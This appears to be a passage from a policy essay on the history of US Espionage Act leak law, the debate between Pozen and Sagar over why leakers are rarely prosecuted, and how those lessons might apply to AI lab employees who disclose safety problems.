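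Another provision, which drew far less attention, forbade passing defence information to anyone "not entitled to receive it". It later became sections 793(d) and (e), the subsections that most threaten a press source today. The original bill had also empowered the president to designate secret information and decide who could have it. The negotiators deleted that power without explaining why, so the Act did not say who decided whether someone was entitled to the information.

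### Narrower laws, and one broader one

In 1929 the State Department closed its code-breaking office, and Herbert Yardley, who had run it, wrote a book that included decoded Japanese dispatches. In late 1932 the department learned that he had finished a second manuscript and asked for a law to stop him. After hardly any debate, the House passed a bill that would have made it a crime to publish almost any government document for a purpose "prejudicial to the safety or interest of the United States". The Senate Judiciary Committee narrowed it to diplomatic codes and coded messages disclosed by people who had learned of them in federal jobs. Even the Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, said he had never contemplated the House bill's effects on the press.

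After the Second World War, Congress again declined to make disclosure in general a crime. The congressional committee that investigated the attack on Pearl Harbor recommended legislation "fully protecting the security of classified matter", but the House Judiciary Committee chose to protect "only a small category" of it, codes and communications intelligence. An earlier draft would also have banned publishing anything the government had sent in code, including a great many military and diplomatic telegrams, but the committee removed that provision. The American Society of Newspaper Editors supported the narrower bill, which Congress passed in 1950 and placed in section 798 the following year.

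About four months after passing the communications intelligence law, Congress widened the Espionage Act through the Internal Security Act of 1950. That act was mostly about domestic communism, but it included a change that the Justice Department wanted because of Whittaker Chambers, a former communist courier who had hidden film of government papers. Under the 1917 law, someone in his position committed a crime by keeping such papers only after an official demanded them back. The new section 793(e) removed the need for a demand. It applied to anyone with unauthorised possession of defence information, and covered both keeping the information and passing it on.

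Senator Harley Kilgore warned that the bill might turn "practically every newspaper in the United States" into a criminal. Its sponsor, Pat McCarran, asked for opinions. The attorney general replied that only spies, saboteurs and others who would weaken internal security had anything to fear. The Library of Congress's research service said that newspapers were safe if they had no wrongful intent, but it reached that conclusion by applying an intent requirement to parts of section 793 that had none. McCarran then restored a clause stating that the Act authorised no censorship and did not limit freedom of the press. Kilgore accepted the changes to section 793 but still opposed the rest of the Act.

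The wording of section 793 did not change, so in 1950 Congress passed a broad ban on disclosing defence information, after assurances that the law was not one. Edgar and Schmidt write that Congress "said it, but seems not to have meant it."

### Bills to protect everything classified

Most later proposals would have made disclosing classified information a crime in itself, so that prosecutors would not have to prove in open court that the information concerned the national defence. The Commission on Government Security, usually called the Wright Commission, recommended such a law in 1957 after it "found to its dismay" that a former official who disclosed classified information without subversive intent faced no criminal penalty. Senator Norris Cotton introduced the proposal as a bill, but the Judiciary Committee never endorsed it, and the executive branch abandoned it as politically untenable.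 Senator John Stennis proposed a similar change to section 793 in 1962, which also failed.

In 1973, two years after Ellsberg gave the Pentagon Papers to the press, President Nixon's administration proposed a rewrite of the federal criminal code that would have made it a crime for current or former federal employees to disclose classified information. Offenders could have gone to prison for three years, and could not have argued in defence that the information should never have been classified. Time's *The Press* observed that any future Ellsberg would also lose the defence that the disclosure had done no harm. Separate clauses would have punished anyone, in or out of government, who knowingly gave defence information to an unauthorised person. Congress did not enact any of these provisions.

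The proposal of 2000 came closest to becoming law. It would have added a section 798A, covering anyone with current or past authorised access to classified information. Knowingly disclosing such information to a person without access would have carried up to three years in prison. The proposal exempted disclosures to federal courts and to members and committees of Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of National Security Information* (2006), supporters wanted prosecutors to have to prove only that the information was or had been properly classified, not that the leak had damaged national security or would do so.

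Both chambers passed the provision as part of an intelligence bill, and President Clinton vetoed it on November 4, 2000. He accepted that leaks did damage but called the provision "overbroad". He was mainly concerned about officials who brief reporters or discuss policy in public and have to judge what they can safely say. He thought that fear of a criminal referral over "their good faith choice of words" would keep them quiet, and that the provision might also deter former officials from teaching and writing. He considered it especially unwise to take that risk when so much information was classified. Sources who reveal wrongdoing would have benefited from the veto, but Clinton's argument was at least as much about protecting officials' routine discussions with reporters and the public.

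Members proposed the same text again in the next Congress, but this time they ordered a review of whether it was needed. In his October 2002 report, Attorney General John Ashcroft acknowledged that there was no general ban, but concluded that existing laws allowed the government to prosecute those responsible for the kinds of leak that had occurred, "if they can be identified". He wrote that a law written for leaks might help investigators, but that it was unclear whether it would deter leakers or make them easier to find. A senator reintroduced the 2000 text in 2006, but it did not get out of committee.

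WikiLeaks's publications in 2010 prompted another round of bills, several of which the Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Prohibitions on the Publication of Classified Defense Information* (2011) covers. The SHIELD Act, introduced in both chambers, would have extended section 798 to cover human sources as well as communications intelligence. A bill from Senator Ben Cardin was closer to the vetoed provision. It would have made it a crime for people with authorised access to disclose properly classified information in breach of their secrecy agreements. Neither bill passed. In 2012 the Senate Intelligence Committee proposed non-criminal measures, including the loss of pensions and limits on officials' contact with reporters, but dropped most of them after objections led by Senator Ron Wyden.

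Some recent bills, including the proposed Ellsberg Act, would narrow the Espionage Act. The Espionage Act Reform Act of 2022, as Mulligan and Elsea describe it, would have confined parts of the law to people with official access to classified information. Anyone else would have been liable only for directly helping with the offence, or paying for it, with the specific intent to harm the United States or to benefit a foreign government at US expense. The bill would have protected a reporter who merely received and published a leak, but not the source. So far, neither bills like these nor the ones that would have widened the Act have become law.

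### What Congress was willing to protect

The bans that Congress did pass each cover one kind of secret.

| Law | What it protects | Whom it binds | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 952 (1933) | Diplomatic codes and messages sent in them | People who had access through federal employment | Wilful; no intent to harm needed |
| Sections 795 and 797 (1938) | Pictures and plans of military sites and equipment that the president designates | Anyone | No intent to harm needed |
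| Section 798 (1950) | Codes and communications intelligence | Anyone | Knowing and wilful; no intent to harm needed |
| Atomic Energy Act (1954) | Nuclear weapons data | Anyone; a lesser offence covers government staff and contractors | Intent to harm the United States or help a foreign nation, or reason to believe this will happen; neither needed for the lesser offence |
| Intelligence Identities Protection Act (1982) | Names of covert agents | People with access to classified information; outsiders who make a practice of exposing agents | Knowledge that the agent is covert; for outsiders, also reason to believe that exposure will impair intelligence work |

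Congress named the subject matter in each of these laws, so the crime does not cover everything an official stamps secret. In these categories, a single disclosure can do harm that is hard to undo. A foreign government that learns its code has been broken can change the code, and Yardley's book allegedly led Japan to do so. Most of the laws are harsher on people who accepted a duty of secrecy than on outsiders, though sections 797 and 798 treat the two alike. Specific events often prompted these laws. The covert agents law followed a campaign by Philip Agee, a former CIA officer, to publish the names of the agency's operatives around the world.

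Britain's law is much broader. Mulligan and Elsea note that commentators often contrast the American patchwork of laws with the Official Secrets Act 1989, which makes it a crime to disclose or keep many classes of government information. The Act is narrower than the section of a 1911 law it replaced, which covered almost anything an official learned at work. In most of the Act's categories the prosecution must show that the disclosure was damaging, but members of the security and intelligence services commit an offence by disclosing anything about that work. Defendants cannot argue that a disclosure was in the public interest. Edgar and Schmidt, writing under the older law, thought Britain could better tolerate such strictness because the ministers who held the secrets sat in Parliament and could speak freely there. Congress had no assured access to security information, and its Foreign Relations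 Committee had failed to obtain the Pentagon Papers when it asked for them.

### Whether the failed bills limit the Espionage Act

Edgar and Schmidt argued from this history that courts should not apply sections 793(d) and (e) of the Espionage Act to people who disclose defence information to inform public debate. In 1917, Congress rejected a ban on publication. Over the following decades it passed narrow bans that would have been largely unnecessary if the Act already covered the same disclosures. The clearest evidence is from 1950, when the committees reporting on the communications intelligence bill wrote that existing law punished such disclosures only if the person intended to injure the United States. Officials who asked for new laws had repeatedly told Congress much the same. Until the Ellsberg case, prosecutors had never used the Act against people preparing to publish.

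The professors acknowledged that the text was the weak point in their argument. They conceded that, to protect public debate, a court would have to give "willfully" a meaning that probably no member of Congress had in mind. They rejected the easier argument, made by the *New York Times* in the Pentagon Papers litigation, that "communicates" does not include "publishes", because it would make reading a secret document to a crowd lawful but reading it to a friend a crime. They also saw no basis in the wording for protecting a newspaper but not its source, because the two subsections describe communication in the same terms.

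Their argument was about existing law, not what the law ought to be. They thought Congress could reasonably punish some disclosures by government employees, provided that a jury could weigh the information's value to the public against its importance to defence. This would have been a public-interest defence, which excuses an unlawful disclosure because its value outweighs its harm. The Espionage Act contains no such defence.

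Some Supreme Court justices had already read the same history differently. The Court refused in 1971 to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, but Justice White, in *New York Times v United States*, pointed to several criminal laws that might still apply, including the precise bans in sections 797 and 798. In his view, the 1917 Congress had refused to let the government block publication in advance, but had not ruled out prosecution afterwards. Edgar and Schmidt replied that the clause's own supporters had described it as a punishment after publication, so Congress must have rejected more than advance censorship when it defeated the clause. Their reading is stronger as history, but White's shows that a judge can interpret a rejected clause very differently.

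The main test in court was *United States v. Morison*. Samuel Morison, a civilian analyst in naval intelligence, gave classified satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier to *Jane's Defence Weekly*, a British military magazine. A jury convicted him in 1985 under section 793 and for theft of government property, and he was sentenced to two years in prison. On appeal he argued that Congress had aimed the Act at spies and that he lacked the intent espionage requires. The Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the conviction in 1988, finding no exception in the wording of section 793 for a source who goes to the press. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the ruling, it was enough that Morison meant to sell photographs he clearly knew to be classified. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

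*Morison* largely settled that sources can be prosecuted under the Act for leaking to the press, but it did not decide whether a newspaper commits a crime by publishing. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson, who voted to uphold the conviction, wrote separately that "the dangers of secretive government have been well documented". *Restoring the Balance Between Secrecy and Transparency* (Wells, 2017) quotes this passage in arguing for changes to the Act. The ruling binds trial courts in Maryland and Virginia, home to the NSA, the CIA and the Pentagon, where prosecutors bring many leak cases. It remained precedent after Clinton pardoned Morison in January 2001, eleven weeks after the veto.

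*Morison* also shows why a failed bill is poor evidence of what existing law permits. Members vote against a bill for different reasons, and some bills fail for reasons unrelated to their merits. The 1917 press clause passed the Senate by 50 votes and then lapsed because the session ended. A Congress that declines to ban leaks may want them to remain legal, or it may believe, as Ashcroft advised in 2002, that they are already illegal. What members thought about the Act in 1957 or 2000 is also only indirect evidence of what the Congresses of 1917 and 1950 meant by it. Judges generally give more weight to the enacted words, and the words of section 793 are broad.

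The same history is better evidence of what Congress can be persuaded to pass. Presidents, a government commission and senior senators have supported a general ban, often soon after a damaging disclosure. They have repeatedly lost to opposition from newspapers, legislators wary of executive power and, in 2000, a president worried about his own officials. But Congress has not resisted reliably. Broad bans passed the Senate in February 1917, the House in May 1917 and again in 1933, and both chambers in 2000. A different president might have signed the 2000 bill instead of vetoing it that November, which would have made it a crime to disclose anything properly classified.

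All of these bills concerned government secrets, so they are only indirect evidence of how Congress would treat the secrets of AI labs. The objection that citizens need leaks to judge their government is weaker when the secrets belong to a company, and Congress has been more willing to protect company secrets. In 1996 it made trade secret theft a federal crime, regardless of the secret's subject. If Congress writes a new secrecy law for AI, its past preference for narrow categories suggests it would protect something specific, such as model weights, rather than everything a lab marks confidential. Such a law would not cover most safety disclosures, since staff can usually describe evaluation results and incident reports without revealing the weights.

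## The view that disclosures to the public will mostly go unpunished

Since 2009 prosecutors have brought charges over about 2% of the leaks that agencies referred to them. Every modern president has denounced leaks, yet prosecutions stayed rare through wars, scandals and changes of party. This leniency therefore probably results from how large organisations work, rather than from presidents' indifference. An AI company also keeps secrets, talks to reporters and depends on public trust, so on this view it will mostly not punish its own leakers either.

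Britain provides some support for this view, because it also did not prosecute most leakers, despite having a different system of government and different free speech law. Pozen counted twelve people prosecuted for leaks under the Official Secrets Act 1989 between 1990 and 2013, close to the American number for those years, though a higher rate given Britain's much smaller government. A parliamentary committee found that most British leaks were political and came mainly from ministers and their advisers. Pozen thinks the two countries' leak laws, which commentators usually contrast, have largely converged, both on paper and in how rarely prosecutors use them.

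### The practical obstacles

The usual explanation is that investigators cannot find the source. President George W. Bush said in 2006, "It turns out you never can find the leaker." Hundreds of people may know a secret, and a reporter can build a story from pieces that several of them supplied. Some apparent leaks are just good reporting from public material.

Pozen accepts this but thinks officials have made the search harder than it needs to be. The reporter nearly always knows the source, but for decades the Justice Department's rules discouraged prosecutors from asking. President Reagan tried to introduce lie-detector tests and to make officials give notice before they spoke to the press. His secretary of state, George Shultz, announced that nobody in his department would take the tests, and the plan lasted three weeks. According to FBI records that a journalist obtained in 2006, agents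 abandoned many leak investigations because the agency whose information had leaked would not cooperate. Between 2005 and 2009, the FBI found suspects in about half the leaks it investigated, though it may have taken on only the cases it expected to solve.

Even when they have a suspect, prosecutors may fear that a trial will reveal more than the leak did. They have to show a jury why the information mattered, and the defendant can threaten to reveal more secrets, a tactic known as graymail. Congress responded in 1980 with the Classified Information Procedures Act, which lets judges hold closed hearings and lets prosecutors substitute a summary for a secret document. Congress had leaks specifically in mind, but prosecutions did not increase. Prosecutors first relied on the act in a leak trial in 1985, when they convicted Morison on every count. The act helped them less in the case against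 Drake. After the judge's rulings on evidence, the government decided that a trial would expose sensitive NSA activities and settled for a misdemeanour plea. A trial can therefore put secrets at risk, but for decades prosecutors hardly tested how great that risk was. They can also avoid it with a plea bargain, or by charging a suspect with lying to investigators, which they can prove without revealing any secrets.

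The First Amendment mainly makes convictions of publishers uncertain, because courts have strongly protected journalists who print secrets but given almost no protection to the officials who supply the secrets. A source's best hope is the jury. A former Justice Department official told Pozen that even the Espionage Act's name can hurt the prosecution, because it leads jurors to expect a traitor. Juries nevertheless convicted both Morison and Sterling.

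Prosecution also draws attention to a leak, because it confirms that the information was genuine and gives newspapers a reason to print it again. An agency could avoid this by disciplining the source quietly, and the presidential order on classified information requires a penalty for every knowing, wilful or negligent disclosure. Pozen asked a dozen agencies for their records of such penalties since 1970. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Departments of Energy, State and the Treasury found no record of penalising anyone for a press leak. Such searches can miss cases. But quiet discipline needs no jury, reveals no secrets and makes few headlines, so if those were the main obstacles to punishing leakers, agencies should have used it often.

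Similar obstacles haven't stopped prosecutors in other kinds of case either. Foreign agents should be harder to catch than press sources, because no newspaper story alerts investigators that a secret has got out. Yet a Senate study found that the executive branch took spying "much more seriously than leaks". In the 2009 fiscal year, the Justice Department's public corruption unit oversaw about 2,500 investigations and helped convict more than 850 federal officials. Pozen concedes that spy cases may be easier to charge as conspiracies, and that jurors may be less sceptical of them. He thinks the practical obstacles only partly explain why leak prosecutions are rare.

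### Leaks, plants and "pleaks"

Pozen argues that the officials who could order a crackdown on leaks leave a strict law largely unused because they benefit from the disclosures it forbids. He calls this permissive enforcement.

Pozen sorts anonymous disclosures by how far the president has approved them. A plant is a disclosure that the president or a close adviser makes or orders to serve the administration's purposes. A leak, in the strict sense, has no approval from anyone in authority. Manning's transfer of files to WikiLeaks is a clear example. Most disclosures fall between the two, and Pozen calls these "pleaks". For instance, a senior official might have general permission to discuss a subject with a reporter, but no permission to reveal the particular secret that comes up. To judge how authorised a disclosure is, Pozen considers how close the speaker is to the president, how well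 the disclosure serves the president's wishes, and whether the president would have let that person make it in that way.

Planted leaks are useful because they let the government release information without officially taking responsibility for it. In 2012 newspapers cited unnamed officials in reporting that the CIA was flying armed drones over Yemen, in a classified programme, with the Yemeni government's consent. Pozen supposes, for the sake of argument, that the White House planted the story. Doing so would have let it build public support for the strikes and signal respect for international law without publicly embarrassing Yemen's leaders. The CIA could also keep refusing to confirm that it had any records of the programme, because courts hold that only an official disclosure ends its right to refuse.

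A plant works only if readers cannot be sure that it is one, so, as Pozen writes, "plants need to be watered with leaks." If prosecutors charged a dozen leakers every year, they would never charge people who spoke with the president's approval, and most other sources would stop talking. Observers would soon conclude that any anonymous story that nobody investigated had come from the White House. Foreign governments would treat it as an official statement, and reporters who printed it would look like mouthpieces. When officials tolerate real leaks, the origin of each story stays uncertain.

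Pleaks give senior officials a more personal reason to avoid investigations. An investigator cannot know at the outset whether a source had permission, and the source may turn out to be a cabinet secretary. The special prosecutor who investigated the naming of a CIA officer in the 2000s won a conviction against Lewis Libby, the vice president's chief of staff, for perjury and obstruction of justice. Senior officials can usually prevent such inquiries because agency leaders largely control whether their agency reports a leak to the Justice Department. Outside the intelligence agencies, leaders almost never report one.

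The executive branch also gains from leaks in ways that have little to do with planting. The government made more than 95 million classification decisions in the 2012 fiscal year, and that much secrecy makes people suspicious. If they believe that serious abuses will eventually reach the newspapers, they may be more willing to trust a president with secret powers. Officials also use the press to send messages to the president or to undercut a rival department, and members of Congress learn about secret programmes without having to investigate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Leaks* suggests that Pozen's theory might also explain why executive officials have been lukewarm about bills to punish leakers.

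Even when the government rarely prosecutes leakers, officials can punish them informally. President Obama's chief of staff, Rahm Emanuel, reportedly screamed at suspected leakers, including the occasional cabinet secretary. After the White House blamed a State Department aide for a leak about Africa policy, the aide was no longer welcome at its strategy sessions. Exclusion hurts people whose influence depends on attending such meetings, but it has little effect on someone like Manning, a private posted abroad who never attended them. So junior staff, who have the least to gain from leaking, also run the greater risk of formal punishment.

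### Sagar's reply

Rahul Sagar, in *Creaky Leviathan*, agrees that the executive benefits from plants and pleaks. But he doubts that it benefits from leaks in the strict sense, because many of them embarrass the White House or damage security. He also doubts that such leaks hide plants very well. Anyone who follows politics closely can ask whose interests a story serves, and several commentators concluded that the White House was behind the drone stories. The president may also have the right to disclose secrets at will. If so, plants are legal, which leaves less unpunished crime to explain.

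Sagar says the executive is "unable and unwilling" to stop real leaks, but he attributes the unwillingness to fear of the public reaction, not to any benefit from the leaks. If prosecutors routinely subpoenaed American reporters, he argues, sources would go to foreign publishers, as Snowden did with the *Guardian*. Lie detectors are also an unreliable way to find leakers. The executive faces political pressure too, because the press treats almost any action against a journalist as an attack on the First Amendment. In 2012 the Associated Press published details of an al-Qaeda bomb plot after the White House had asked it not to. When prosecutors later obtained its phone records, the newspaper industry's trade association condemned the seizure and did not criticise the story.

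Pozen and Sagar sometimes interpret the same event differently. Attorney General Eric Holder told associates that he did not want leak prosecutions to be his legacy. Pozen thinks Holder was using the press to tell prosecutors to slow down, while Sagar thinks months of bad publicity had worn the administration down.

### Evidence that would separate them

If leak prosecutions are rare mainly because the government is unable to bring them, they should rise when an obstacle disappears. If they are rare because officials gain from leaks, they should stay rare even when sources are easy to find, as Pozen predicted in 2013. The evidence is mixed. Access logs have made sources much easier to trace, as the Brinksman case shows, and prosecutions have risen from about 1% of referrals between 2005 and 2009 to about 2% since. The increase fits Sagar's account, but prosecutions are still rare, which fits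 Pozen's. Pozen's own count of prosecutions under Obama rose from six in the draft introduction that Wittes (2013) reproduced in *Readings* that February to eight in the published article. His prediction is also hard to refute, because he did not say how many prosecutions would count as substantial and he allowed that new technology might upset the arrangement.

Referrals are a better test of willingness, because an agency can report a leak with little effort and without a suspect. In records obtained by The Intercept, the CIA accounted for more than 64% of referrals and the NSA for another 15%. The CIA's referrals jumped in 2017, when Mike Pompeo ran the agency, and many of them concerned leaks from months or years earlier, under Obama, which the agency could presumably have reported at the time. A new director's priorities explain the jump better than any new ability to catch people, which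 supports Pozen's view.

Events since 2025 give Sagar more support. The Justice Department dropped its limits on seeking reporters' records, which were self-imposed, as Pozen said, but pressure from judges then made prosecutors withdraw most of their subpoenas. Gosztola (2026), in *The Leak Investigations Will Continue Until Morale Improves*, relays a report in *The Atlantic* that officials had discussed arresting journalists. Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, reportedly pushed back. Her successor, Stephen Miller, insisted that journalists would soon give up their sources. Wiles's resistance would fit Sagar's account if she feared a public outcry, or Pozen's if she wanted to protect the White House's own dealings with the press.

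The charges against Comey show that rank alone does not protect a leaker, but they seem consistent with Pozen's theory, even though it implies that senior officials are fairly safe. Comey had run the FBI, and in 2003, as acting attorney general, he gave the special prosecutor in the Libby case his powers. But by 2026 he was an opponent of the president and long out of office, so nobody in the White House needed his contacts with reporters.

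Researchers could test Pozen's claim that planted stories need real leaks to be believed by comparing how far people believe anonymous stories before and after a crackdown on leaks. The second Trump administration may provide such a crackdown. By April 2025 several agencies, including the FBI, were giving lie-detector tests to suspected leakers, as The Intercept (2025) reported, and the Washington Examiner's *White House touts fewer leaks* describes the administration as proud of its results. If this White House can still plant stories that people believe, Pozen has overstated how much planted stories depend on leaks.

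On present evidence, Pozen better explains why agencies so rarely report leaks or discipline anyone for them. Sagar's account is stronger for leaks that no senior person wanted, and most safety disclosures to the press would be of that kind.

### From the government to an AI lab

Pozen thought some of his arguments might apply to other types of institution, but his evidence is about the federal executive, and Sagar does not discuss companies. The comparison below is therefore an inference that neither of them makes. "Reverses" means that a factor that protects a government source makes punishment more likely in a lab.

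| Reason for leniency in government | What changes in an AI lab | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators cannot find the source | The lab owns the laptops, message systems and access logs, and few people may know a given result | Weakens |
| A trial may reveal more secrets | A lawsuit could expose internal documents, but a dismissal needs no trial | Holds for lawsuits only |
| The First Amendment and juries make conviction uncertain | The First Amendment does not restrain a private employer, and a manager can dismiss someone without a jury | Reverses |
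| Punishment draws attention to the leak | Customers, legislators and possible recruits would all hear about it | Holds |
| Senior officials leak too, and gain from a permissive system | Executives brief reporters, but seldom gain from news of a safety failing | Weakens |
| A crackdown provokes political opposition | A lab has no voters, but its researchers can leave for a competitor | Holds in part |

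The best reason to expect leniency from a lab is that punishing a researcher would bring bad publicity. Dismissing someone who has warned of a danger suggests that the warning was worth suppressing. It also shows other researchers how the company treats dissent, and the best of them can easily find work elsewhere. A government has less reason to worry about losing staff, since an intelligence analyst who is unhappy with the CIA cannot take the same job at a rival agency. Still, a lab's managers may decide to accept the bad publicity. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 even though the story was bound to reach the press.

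Pozen's theory fits some lab leaks better than others. An employee who hints that the next model will be astonishing is doing something like pleaking, and managers have little reason to object. But a report that a model's safeguards failed helps critics and competitors, so managers could easily punish it while tolerating the hints. In government, tolerated leaks provide cover for planted ones. A lab probably doesn't need the same cover, because it depends less on deniable disclosures than a White House does. It can usually announce its news without embarrassing a foreign ally or worrying about a public records law.

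A lab might still gain in the way a secretive government does, by being easier to trust. Legislators may be more willing to leave a company alone if they believe its staff would speak up about a serious danger. This is probably the best argument that a far-sighted lab would tolerate safety disclosures. However, a lab could earn much of the same trust by letting staff take their concerns to a regulator or an outside evaluator while forbidding them to talk to newspapers.

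A lab should usually find a source more easily than the FBI did in the 2000s. If it logs access to its files, it could search its own systems much as investigators did in the Brinksman case. But it cannot get a search warrant, or monitor a conversation in a café or a message from a personal phone. A lab that sued over a leak might try to subpoena the reporter instead. Stern (2026), in *Journalists Could Be Forced to Out Their Sources*, describes a scientist who subpoenaed a journalist for her sources, and warns that investigative reporting will suffer unless the Supreme Court takes up the case.

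The largest difference comes after the source is identified. Most of the suspects the FBI identified between 2005 and 2009 never faced charges. Suppose, using invented proportions, that a lab traced half of its safety disclosures and dismissed half of the people responsible. One disclosure in four would then lead to a dismissal, so the lab could spare half of the people it caught and still punish far more often than the government does.

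A manager can also punish someone without dismissing them. Pozen expects informal penalties to work best in close-knit professions where people have a lot to lose from exclusion, and AI research is such a profession. A researcher who loses access to a project or to computing power may be unable to do their work. Outsiders would probably never hear of these penalties, so a lab could look lenient even if its staff knew that it punished people for disclosures.

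The prediction that disclosures will go unpunished is more convincing for employees who resign before speaking, provided the lab has no other hold over them, such as shares they have yet to sell. Pozen notes that officials who have left government can escape administrative discipline, and similarly a lab cannot dismiss or sideline someone who has already left. It would have to sue, which means publicity, a judge and the risk of having to hand over internal documents.

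## The view that leniency is discretionary and can be withdrawn

Prosecutors often decide whether to charge a leaker years after the leak, and under a different president. Obama's Justice Department charged Thomas Drake and Jeffrey Sterling over leaks from the Bush years. It investigated Julian Assange but didn't charge him, and Trump's Justice Department later did. Anyone who judged the risk by prosecutors' behavior at the time of the leak would have misjudged it.

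Officials have so far chosen to enforce the ban rarely, but they remain free to change course. As long as the ban stays in force, the executive branch decides whom to punish, including people whose disclosures of wrongdoing embarrass it. In a 2021 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Jameel Jaffer calls the resulting decisions "unprincipled". The executive cares less about consistency than the courts do and is more exposed to political pressure. It is also badly placed to judge the value of disclosures about its own misconduct.

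McCraw and Gikow (2011) describe the older arrangement as an "unspoken bargain of mutual restraint", in which newspapers handled secrets responsibly and the government mostly tolerated leaks. Sources were not party to this bargain between officials and the press, and nobody could enforce it on their behalf.

### The law stayed the same

The offences in section 793 have barely changed since 1950, so a new law cannot explain why leak prosecutions rose after 2009, or why four began in 2026. Benkler (2014), in *A Public Accountability Defense for National Security Leakers and Whistleblowers*, thinks prosecutors became more aggressive in the first rise because the government had more to hide. Most of the sixteen leak and whistleblowing cases he counted over the previous decade concerned what insiders saw as systemic abuse after the September 11 attacks. He rejects the explanation that prosecutions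 rose because computers made documents easy to copy and more people leaked. He found no robust evidence that leaks had become more common, and only two of the sixteen cases, Manning's and Snowden's, depended on computers and the internet.

The cases he cites only partly support that conclusion. He describes Sterling and Stephen Kim as ordinary Washington leakers caught up in a crackdown, and he does not think either exposed wrongdoing. Prosecutors never charged two of the sources who revealed Bush's warrantless wiretapping, one of the clearest abuses on his list.

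Technology probably matters more for catching leakers, as Benkler accepts. Computer records led investigators to Reality Winner and later to Ian Brinksman. Jaffer adds that national security letters let the government obtain phone records without a judge's approval, and usually forbid the phone company to tell anyone. Investigators can therefore identify a reporter's source without the public dispute that a subpoena causes. The limits that attorneys general Eric Holder and Merrick Garland placed on subpoenas did not cover these letters.

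The Justice Department's internal rules may also affect how often it prosecutes leaks. *The Volatility of the U.S. Government's Effort to Prosecute Unauthorized Disclosures* (Okuyama, 2019) reviewed 21 cases and found that the department relaxed its usual constraints in 2005 and 2006, both on investigating the press and on how broadly it read the Espionage Act. Eight charges followed between 2009 and 2013. Under Obama's direction, the department then tightened the constraints, and it brought no such charges between October 2013 and September 2016. This timing is consistent with the rules having an effect, but two shifts in a small number of cases are weak evidence, and other causes may have contributed, since the first charges came three years or more after the constraints were relaxed.

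A source has little reason to care which explanation is right. Officials made most of these changes without asking Congress, and nobody could have learned of them by reading the Espionage Act.

### What a defendant can argue

Once prosecutors bring a case, the source's reasons matter little. Thoelecke (2026) writes in *The Public Interest Defense* that the Espionage Act "treats motive as irrelevant", and Mulligan and Elsea found no acquittal on public-interest grounds. Samuel Morison argued that his satellite photographs would alert Americans to the Soviet threat, but the appeals court held that this did not negate his intent.

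Defendants have done no better by arguing that other leakers were not prosecuted. John Kiriakou said the government had singled him out for publicly criticising the CIA. The AIPAC lobbyists tried to subpoena several senior officials to show that passing information through back channels was normal in Washington. Hudson Institute's *Secrecy, Leaks, and Selective Prosecution* favours punishing low-level leakers but concedes that claims of selective prosecution "have gone nowhere in the courtroom". The long history of tolerance might reassure a source who is considering a leak, but the source could not rely on it as a defence if prosecuted.

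Defendants' remaining option is leniency, and Jaffer points out that they have to address their justifications to the executive, which controls plea offers, sentencing recommendations and pardons. Obama shortened Manning's sentence and Clinton pardoned Morison, but both decisions were as discretionary as the prosecutions. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan had urged Clinton to pardon Morison, writing that "an evenhanded prosecution of leakers could imperil an entire administration".

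### The Petraeus plea

In August 2011 David Petraeus gave Paula Broadwell, his biographer, with whom he was having an affair, access to notebooks containing the identities of covert officers, war strategy and accounts of his discussions with the president. In October 2012, as director of the CIA, he called Kiriakou's conviction an "important victory for our agency". Three days later he lied to FBI agents about the notebooks, according to VICE News' *David Petraeus to Plead Guilty to Giving His Mistress Access*.

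The Justice Department charged David Petraeus with one misdemeanour count of removing and keeping classified material. Just Security's *Lessons from Petraeus's Guilty Plea for Trump's Classified Docs Investigation* notes that the department did not charge him with making false statements. Prosecutors recommended two years' probation and a $40,000 fine. The judge thought the offence serious enough to raise the fine to the maximum of $100,000.

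Kim was then eight months into his 13-month sentence. He had discussed one report with a Fox News journalist without handing over a copy, and The Intercept's *Petraeus Plea Deal Reveals Two Tier Justice System* (2015) says that court documents called the report a "nothing burger". His lawyer, Abbe Lowell, wrote to the prosecutors three days after the Petraeus deal became public. According to Lowell (2015), the prosecutors had refused to let Kim plead guilty to a misdemeanour largely because he had lied to the FBI, and partly because they doubted that his motives were about policy. Petraeus had also lied to the FBI, and Lowell argued that Petraeus's motives were worse.

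An important difference between the two cases is that Kim was talking to a reporter, whereas Broadwell's published book, according to Military Times' *Petraeus to plead guilty to mishandling classified information* (2015), contained none of the classified information. In *Thoughts on the Petraeus Plea*, Wittes (2015) gives weight to Petraeus having made nothing public and considers the comparisons with other leakers faulty. He still could not defend the deal on the facts Petraeus had admitted, above all the lie. Lowell thought Kim should have had the same deal, and did not ask for Petraeus to be treated more harshly.

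Other cases suggest that rank is only part of the explanation. James Hitselberger, a Navy contract linguist, gave classified material to the Hoover Institution, a think tank. Prosecutors first charged him with three Espionage Act counts, but he ended up with a misdemeanour under the statute they used for Petraeus and a sentence of time served. James Comey was far more senior than either Kim or Hitselberger, and prosecutors charged him after he had become the president's opponent. Being in favour when prosecutors decide may matter as much as rank, and a source is even less able to predict that.

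### Benkler's defence and the objection to it

Benkler wants Congress to let courts weigh the value of a leak through a "public accountability defence", a form of public-interest defence that both sources and journalists could use. Defendants would have to show that the information could reasonably be seen as exposing a substantial violation of law, or serious systemic error, incompetence or malfeasance. They would also need to have taken reasonable steps to limit the harm, such as removing names or choosing a newspaper experienced in handling secrets, and to have used a channel likely to inform the public.

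The government would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the harm was specific, imminent and substantial, and that it outweighed the expected benefit. Damage to the country's reputation from the wrongdoing itself would not count.

The leaker's motives would matter less than what the leak revealed. The court would presume that a disclosure was reasonable if it concerned certain subjects, including surveillance programmes, grave human rights violations and misstatements in decisions to go to war. Later events could also help the defendant. For example, if Congress passed a law to correct the practice that the leak exposed, that would settle the question of public interest.

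Benkler applies the test to leaks since the Second World War. Daniel Ellsberg would have qualified easily, but Morison, Lawrence Franklin and Sterling would not have. Manning had released too much material that exposed no wrongdoing, and could have used the defence only to seek a shorter sentence. Snowden would qualify overall, although his disclosures about the hacking of specific computers probably would not on their own. Kim's claim would be very weak or fail outright, so the defence probably would not have narrowed the gap between his treatment and Petraeus's. The defence is designed to protect people who expose wrongdoing, and would not make prosecutors treat other leakers equally.

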